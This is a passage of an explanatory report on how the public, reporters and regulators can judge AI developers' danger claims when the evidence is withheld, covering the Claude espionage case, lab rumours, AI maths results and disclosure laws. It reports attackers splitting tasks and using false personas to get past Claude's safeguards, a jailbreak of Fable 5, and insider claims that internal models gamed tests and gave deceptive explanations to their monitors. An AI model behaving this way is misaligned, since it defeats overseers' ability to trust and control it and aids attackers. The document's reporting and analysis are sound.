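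Researchers have measured how much AI news depends on companies, although the best-known figures are old. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute analysed 760 articles from six British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. These counts don't show whether coverage is favourable. Martindale, for example, relied heavily on a company document and still called the model a sales pitch. The counts also don't show whether reporters checked what their sources said, which matters more when the evidence is secret.

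### The espionage campaign without indicators

An earlier Anthropic claim met a backlash almost immediately. In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that in mid-September it had detected an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. It said the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that AI had performed 80–90% of the campaign.

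Many security researchers objected that Anthropic's cyberattack report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all off the shelf and, according to CyberScoop, complained that outsiders could do little to validate the account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called it "made up". Others thought the report confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking.

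Indicators would have helped defenders and let outsiders check the claim. A company that found one of the listed addresses in its own records would have evidence of the attack that didn't depend on Anthropic's word. But that evidence would not show how much of the work the AI had done, because a command can look the same in a victim's records whether a person or a model issued it. The most direct evidence of the AI's share was in Anthropic's logs of what the operators asked Claude to do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked for logs, which would have tested the 80–90% figure better than a list of addresses. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) put the dispute over that figure in its headline.

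There are good reasons to withhold some of this material. Attackers can use published indicators to see which addresses to abandon, and raw logs could expose victims or help others get around a model's safeguards. Alerting attackers was less of a concern here than it is with an unpatched flaw, because Anthropic said it had already disrupted the campaign. The company could also have given indicators privately to defenders and said publicly that it had done so.

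The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. This was a large error in a detail that made the attack seem beyond human ability.

MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, later added an entry for the campaign, describing how the operators split attacks into small tasks and adopted false personas to get past Claude's safeguards. The entry attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. MITRE compiles its catalogue largely from published reports, so the entry probably shows that MITRE found Anthropic's account credible, not that anyone had checked the logs.

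### Distrust of companies and fear of AI

Many Americans both distrust AI companies and fear AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Yet 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views.

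People can distrust AI companies and still believe their warnings, since anyone who believes a developer's warning has a good reason to distrust the developer for continuing to build the technology. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news of major AI companies calling for a slowdown, and that 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. The poll doesn't show how many people would have wanted a slowdown without those calls.

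Outlets can also exaggerate fear when they report these polls. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that more than half of Americans believed AI could wipe out humanity. The 63% total in the underlying Politico survey of 2,064 adults combines very different views: 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed the public's negative view of AI on a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry more than on leaders' warnings (quoted in Willison, 2026). Polling offers some support for his view. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite the Mythos announcement, the attack on Hugging Face and several public warnings in between. But people can become more worried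 about a catastrophe without changing their minds about AI in daily life.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both polls had about 1,300 respondents, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

None of these polls measured whether people believe a company that says it has found something dangerous but can't show it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) came somewhat closer in March, when it asked whether businesses were "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". Only 12% said yes and 76% said no, but respondents could have been thinking of something like an undisclosed chatbot on a shopping site. In a separate interview study, YouGov concluded that Americans want AI that "earns trust through proof rather than hype".

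People seem to want someone other than the companies to check. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But in a CBS News poll, most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. Government confirmation of a secret finding might therefore persuade fewer people than the support for independent standards suggests.

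### What might change people's minds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. The event consisted of a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from AI. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people.

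Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. This is roughly what one would expect if people who already know more learn less from a single evening. But the audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The speakers were also making a public argument, not asking the audience to trust them about secret evidence.

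Older research suggests that speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement than when he argued for weaker enforcement. A developer's warning might be more persuasive for the same reason, but only to people who think the warning hurts the developer, not to those who think danger is good advertising.

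No published experiment appears to test how people respond to a danger claim when the evidence is withheld. Researchers could describe the same finding to everyone and vary whether the source is the developer, a departing employee or an outside reviewer, and whether the developer stands to lose money. An ordinary sample would be enough, though a large one would reveal small effects. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly. If it split a sample of that size into two equal groups, it could detect a difference in belief of about one percentage point. An independent researcher should probably design the questions, since the company has an interest in the answers.

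### What a reporter can check without seeing the hazard

A reporter can begin by asking who has seen the evidence and exactly what they saw. Reviewers learn more by running the attack than by reading a summary, and more by choosing which files to inspect than by reading files chosen for them. In the espionage case, a reporter could have asked Anthropic whether it had notified the targeted organisations, then asked those organisations whether they had found signs of an intrusion.

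The terms of access matter as much as the reviewers' expertise. A reporter can ask who paid the reviewers, whether the developer could edit their statement, and whether they were free to say that the evidence was weak. If a confidentiality agreement lets reviewers praise a model but not criticise it, their praise is weak evidence, and the silence of other reviewers doesn't confirm the developer's claims.

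A reporter should find out what each number counts. In Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, "80–90%" could be a share of commands, hours or decisions. If an AI sends 9,990 requests and a person makes the ten choices that determine whom to attack and what to steal, the AI has done 99.9% of the work if every request and choice counts equally, but much less if the choices count for more.

Finally, a reporter can ask for a disclosure date and record it. Carlini and colleagues set a 135-day limit for disclosing the documents behind their hashes, so the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August. But they were still preparing some reports in April, and for those flaws the 135 days had not begun. A reporter therefore needs the date of each report as well as the length of the delay. Carlini and colleagues also promised to announce any relaxation of human review before making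 it, so a reporter can compare the date of that announcement with the date they first sent unreviewed reports.

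## Rumours of secret breakthroughs inside AI laboratories

News of a hidden breakthrough often comes from unnamed employees, a leaked file or an anonymous social media account, so nobody has to answer for it. A reporter can ask a company for a disclosure date only if the company itself has made a claim. An outlet that quotes unnamed sources vouches that they exist and were in a position to know, but it usually hasn't seen the finding.

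A rumour can't be withdrawn the way a public claim can. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, objected right away. He had marked them "open" because he himself knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts. An unnamed source who makes the same mistake can tell the reporter, but has no public statement to retract.

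A company can make a rumour more believable by declining to comment on it. Suppose a listener gives a rumour a 10% chance of being true, and the company denies four in five false rumours but answers "no comment" to the rest and to every true one. Hearing "no comment" then raises the chance to 36%. A company that never comments on any rumour avoids this, because listeners learn nothing from its silence, but it cannot deny false rumours, including harmful ones.

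A denial does little to dispel a rumour unless listeners think the company wouldn't lie. If the company would deny half of the true rumours, a denial lowers the chance that the rumour is true only from 10% to about 6%, and "no comment" still raises it to 22%.

A developer can prove that it has a model by showing it, but to prove that it has no such model, it would have to open all its computers to inspection, and a doubter could still suspect a copy elsewhere. The problem is worse for a company that openly keeps some models to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed such a model in August, said staff used it heavily, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic explained that it routinely trained exploratory versions it didn't intend to release. The disclosure was candid and let outsiders question the company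 about the model, but it also made it easier to believe that Anthropic had other models it hadn't mentioned.

Executives sometimes feed rumours themselves. In September 2023 an anonymous account on X posted that OpenAI had internally achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match humans at unfamiliar tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the claim in a Reddit comment, then edited the comment to say he was joking.

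### Q*, Strawberry and o1

Two months later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, giving only vague reasons, and he returned after four days. Almost immediately, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) offered an explanation. Two people told Reuters that several researchers had sent the board a letter before the dismissal, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter a key development. According to ForkLog's summary of the report, *Media*, they also said it was one of a long list of grievances the board had.

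The discovery reportedly involved a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". It could solve mathematical problems only at the level of a schoolchild, but some staff thought it might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Reuters had not seen the letter.

Other accounts conflicted with this one. Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged Q* in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that the message had only told staff what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. An unnamed source also told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. A week later, when The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". Many people took the word "leak" as confirmation that the project existed.

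In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Consistent with this, former board member Helen Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. Although OpenAI didn't publish the full review, the summary and Toner's account together make it unlikely that a letter about Q* was the main reason for the dismissal. They don't show whether anyone wrote the letter, since researchers could have sent an alarmed letter that made little difference to a board already preparing to act.

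In July 2024 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry, which it said was formerly known as Q*. This time its reporters had seen an internal document. OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead and search the internet on their own to do what the document called "deep research". The company's reply didn't address Strawberry directly. The following month Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in a garden, which led to more speculation.

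OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. When Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, announced o1, he gave a strawberry emoji as another name for it. In February 2025 OpenAI released a tool called deep research, which searched the web much as the leaked document had described.

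The rumours were therefore right that OpenAI was working on a new kind of reasoning, and so were the employees who thought it important, since developers soon built their strongest models this way. Outsiders had guessed from the name that Q* combined two known techniques, Q-learning and A* search. But they could not check this when OpenAI released o1, because the announcement did not mention Q* and the company hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

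The release also did not confirm the most alarming part of the story. OpenAI rated o1's overall risk as "medium", well short of a threat to humanity. The letter's authors may have been worried about where the technique would lead rather than about the first product, but nobody outside OpenAI can judge their predictions without reading the letter.

### The Mythos leak

Anthropic responded much faster in March 2026, when its draft announcement of Mythos leaked. Fortune broke the story, according to its article *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026). Within days, Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. Denying it would have been pointless because the leaked text was the company's own.

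The confirmation did not establish whether the model was as far ahead of others at hacking as the draft claimed. Outsiders could not begin to test that claim until after the official announcement.

By then the rumour had also changed how people understood the decision to withhold the model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) noted that earlier reports of its frightening capabilities had created a lot of hype. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. If so, Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model than people supposed, so the restriction is weaker evidence that the model was dangerous.

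### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two technical worries in the report. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests and get around its guardrails, and models increasingly conceal their reasoning. The most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) introduced the story with "AI FUD is back". It says Axios described the models as having become difficult, "if not impossible",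 to contain or control in internal tests.

Some sources thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that one option was to offer the models' abilities only through certain business, scientific and mathematical applications. The sources' disagreement makes it less likely that they were repeating an agreed message.

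Both companies replied without denying the account. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. The replies support the claim that both companies were worried, but they contain little information about how the unreleased models behaved.

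Some of the report matched what the companies had already admitted. Inc. Russia reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed temporary halts in training and said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to its internal safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman wrote in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The claim that control might be impossible went further than these disclosures, and nobody has published the tests behind it or figures for how often the models deceived their monitors.

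Axios had more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to have been misled by one resentful employee. But their accounts are not fully independent, because colleagues attend the same meetings and repeat the same stories. Readers also can't infer from the number of sources how common alarm is among staff. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% were alarmed, there would still be 100 alarmed people to interview. Anonymity is understandable, since employees who speak openly may lose their jobs and have only limited legal protection, but it prevents outsiders from asking which sources tested the models and which only heard about the results.

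International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it indefensible to delay action until the next year. Inc. Russia was more reserved, pointing out that outsiders could not yet assess the threat because the models' characteristics were still secret.

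### Mathematics from unreleased models

A developer can publish a mathematical proof without releasing the model that found it, and the proof is unlikely to help an attacker. Mathematics is therefore one of the few subjects in which outsiders can check what an unreleased model has done.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not say which ones, so there was nothing to check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained about the lack of detail. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems and had published the results it considered significant enough.

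OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few manuscripts in a day.

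Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relying on Scientific American, credits experts. If OpenAI found it, that would be somewhat reassuring about the company's checks, although finding it before publication would have been better.

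OpenAI supplied proofs for about 42% of the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check in Lean.

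Some of the writing is also hard to follow, which makes the results harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. She also asked OpenAI's ChatGPT, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", though a chatbot's opinion is no substitute for checking the proof.

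Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times says the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because Engadget also says mathematicians still need to assess the results.

Even a correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve, which would show what kinds of problem it fails on.

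The most famous result came from Anthropic, where the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, and it has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also had a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages but considered it unreadable. The newspaper expected the checking to take weeks.

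It took a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's main mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof. They checked it in four ways:

- Experts had already vetted the library's own statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, not an easier one with the same name.
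- Several independent programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Sutherland found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The verified proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. This doesn't indicate doubt about the proof, since the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

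The proof also confirms one of OpenAI's claims, made in an October manuscript, that the same function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows immediately if all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, though OpenAI's own argument for the claim could still be wrong.

Lean can't check how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge credits the model with the crucial steps, and the draft is so long that it's hard to believe a person wrote the proof unaided. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he didn't say in his announcement which version of Claude he had used, but Axios called it an unreleased research version. If that is right, the proof supports the part of the Axios report about how capable the hidden models are, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost control of them.

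### What became of the rumours

Rumours about AI results in mathematics can also be settled quickly. In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) mentioned a rumour that Google DeepMind had matched OpenAI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind announced the result about a day later.

| Rumour | What people said | Later confirmed | Not confirmed | Time taken |
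|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, September 2023 | OpenAI had achieved AGI internally | Nothing | The claim itself | Unconfirmed after three years |
| Q*, November 2023 | Researchers had warned OpenAI's board of a discovery that could threaten humanity | OpenAI was developing a new kind of reasoning | The letter, its role in Altman's dismissal and the danger | Almost ten months, to o1 |
| Strawberry, July 2024 | OpenAI was building models that could reason, plan and do research online | o1 and the deep research tool | How closely o1's method resembled Q* | Two months for o1, about seven for deep research |
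| DeepMind, July 2025 | A DeepMind model had reached gold-medal level | The result | – | About a day |
| Mythos, March 2026 | Anthropic had a model far ahead of others at hacking | The model, and strong results in outside tests | How large its lead was | Days for its existence, weeks or months for its abilities |
| Axios report, November 2026 | Unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control | Both companies had delayed work for safety or security | How often control fails, and how badly | Unresolved in late November |

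This table is not a sound basis for estimating how often such rumours are true, because it contains only rumours that people remember. If 10 of 100 rumours are true, and people remember all ten but only five of the false ones, two-thirds of the rumours they remember will be true. A sceptic who mainly remembers the false ones will underestimate how often rumours are true. Vague rumours add to the problem, since almost any new model will seem to confirm that a company was "close to a breakthrough".

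The times in the last column are also misleadingly short, because a rumour gets a time only once somebody has confirmed it. An average would therefore leave out the rumours that are taking longest to confirm. A fairer test would be to record every rumour when it appears, along with what would count as confirmation, and check the whole list a year later.

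## What regulators can learn when the developer holds the evidence

A regulator may have to decide how to respond to a warning before it can find out whether the warning is true, and it usually knows only what the developer has sent. The developer may want to overstate a danger to win rules that burden its competitors, or to understate one to avoid delays to its product. If the regulator knew which, it could correct for the bias. Often it doesn't, so it can't tell whether the real danger is smaller or larger than the one described.

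A developer can mislead a regulator without sending anything false. Suppose a developer had the records of Claude Mythos Preview's first ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack. Three succeeded and seven failed, so the developer could alarm or reassure a regulator by choosing which one record to send. The regulator would ask for the other nine only if it knew they existed.

Officials have long suspected developers of overstating dangers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that the company was frightening people into passing rules that suited it. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario Amodei published a long rebuttal and that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake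 in Anthropic, defended the company.

Marcus quoted a friend who argued that governments should oversee AI releases because nobody can tell real concern from advertising. But oversight solves that problem only if the overseer can see more of the evidence than the public can.

### The cost of acting and the cost of ignoring a warning

The hospital's earlier choice about security updates follows a general rule that regulators can use too. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *L* the loss that the precaution would prevent if the claim is true. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, and acting costs *C* whatever the truth, so the regulator should act when

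$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the precaution costs a third as much as the loss it would prevent, the threshold for acting is 33%. The earlier 43% belief is therefore high enough to act on. Past hype lowers the belief to 27%, which is too low to justify the precaution, but a reviewer's confirmation would raise it to 77%.

The rule assumes that the precaution would prevent the entire loss. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles to 67%, and only the 77% belief is high enough.

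The same arithmetic shows how much reviewing the evidence is worth. Suppose the precaution costs $1 million and the loss would be $3 million. At 27%, the regulator does nothing and expects to lose about $820,000. If it consults the reviewer from the earlier example first and acts only on confirmed claims, its expected cost falls to about $400,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $420,000 for the review.

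At 43%, a review lowers the expected cost from $1 million to about $570,000, but it delays a precaution the regulator would otherwise take at once. Waiting is worthwhile if less than about 37% of the loss would occur before the reviewer finished. For a flaw that attackers could exploit within days, a regulator might do better to take the precaution first and lift it if the reviewer finds nothing.

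### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report's own schedule illustrates the problem, since it covered research published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

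With most new risks, policymakers wait because nobody has the evidence yet, but a developer that withholds a finding says the evidence already exists. Waiting then achieves little unless something, such as a disclosure deadline, will bring the evidence out. A regulator with the power to demand it could avoid much of the dilemma over whether to wait. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, so a regulator shouldn't expect to receive it just by asking.

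The dilemma is also milder for measures that are easy to reverse. A rule that expires after six months is harder to entrench than a permanent one.

### How officials reacted to Mythos

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large banks on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event.

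AISI had not yet published its tests, so the officials probably relied mainly on Anthropic, which said it had discussed the model with the government before the announcement. But even a 1% chance that the warning was true would have justified the meeting, since it took a few hours of some executives' time, while a successful attack on a large bank could cost billions.

Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". This is hard to reconcile with Logan Graham's remark that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version. If officials thought they had won a concession, they may have given Anthropic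 credit for holding back a release it wasn't going to make.

The administration had little reason to flatter the company. President Trump had tried in February to stop all federal agencies using Claude, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Yet *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that by mid-April the chief of staff was preparing to meet Amodei. It also quotes Sacks, who had by then left his post and still thought people should ask whether any Anthropic warning was part of a "Chicken Little routine", but called this one "more on the real side".

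Sacks argued that as models get better at writing code, they will also get better at finding bugs, and then at combining them into attacks. That argument did not depend on Anthropic's secret evidence. Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's policy chief, similarly said that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have systems like it within months. If that was right, a bank needed better defences soon even if Anthropic had exaggerated what its own model could do.

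British officials had more evidence because AISI had tested the model. On 15 April the government told businesses in an open letter to strengthen their defences. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* describes the letter as reinforcing longstanding guidance. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the warning to AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at attacks than any model AISI had tested before. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, then wrote to operators of essential services and pointed them to the open letter and AISI's evaluation. The security minister also mentioned AISI's tests in a speech published by the UK government (2026). These warnings drew heavily on one evaluation, though a company that received them all might have thought several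 authorities had reached the same conclusion separately.

Danny Kruger, a British MP, also wrote a letter about Mythos. MPs have no power to inspect a model, and a letter takes so little effort that an MP might send one over even a slight concern.

Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and wanted organisations to improve their defences with "10 times urgency". But Fosse 107, citing a Sky News interview, reports that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more vulnerabilities but not finding new kinds of attack.

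*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September a senior Pentagon official called a departing Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction a "doom loop". That warning was a forecast about future systems, and someone who doubts it could still hurry to patch a server, so the remark doesn't reveal what the Pentagon thought of Mythos.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

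In June the US government took a much more expensive step, and this time Anthropic had reason to play the danger down. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that the method let the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time.

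*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the bypasses "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her opinion is better evidence than Anthropic's, though Anthropic chose whom to show the report to.

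The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the method. That doesn't show who was right, because Anthropic would have fixed the weakness whether it was serious or trivial.

Under the decision rule, the controls required far stronger evidence than the April meeting with the banks did, because they took two products away from every customer for more than two weeks. Officials were also in a better position to get that evidence. Fable 5 had been on sale, so government experts could have tried the bypass themselves, then tested Anthropic's defence by trying the same prompts on competing models.

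Ten days before the controls, Trump had signed an order that left government testing voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a framework in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* recounts that Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others in the technology industry.

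The export controls gave officials the bargaining power that the order lacked. In a letter ending them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to tell it about malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. A developer that fears a sudden ban has good reason to cooperate, but also a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses that might provoke one.

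### What the law makes developers show

Legal duties to disclose differ in who receives the evidence and how much of it they can demand.

| Measure | What the developer provides | Who receives it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on request, and access to the model for evaluation | European Commission | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The public for the framework, state officials for the rest | January 2026 |
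| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with a shorter deadline for incidents | The public and state officials | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | Auditors | 2028 |
| US executive order | Early access to a model, if the developer agrees | Federal government | June 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, by promise | Chiefly the companies themselves | September 2026 |

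The EU has the strongest powers in the table. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Officials must protect trade secrets, but the developer can't leave them out of what it hands over. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

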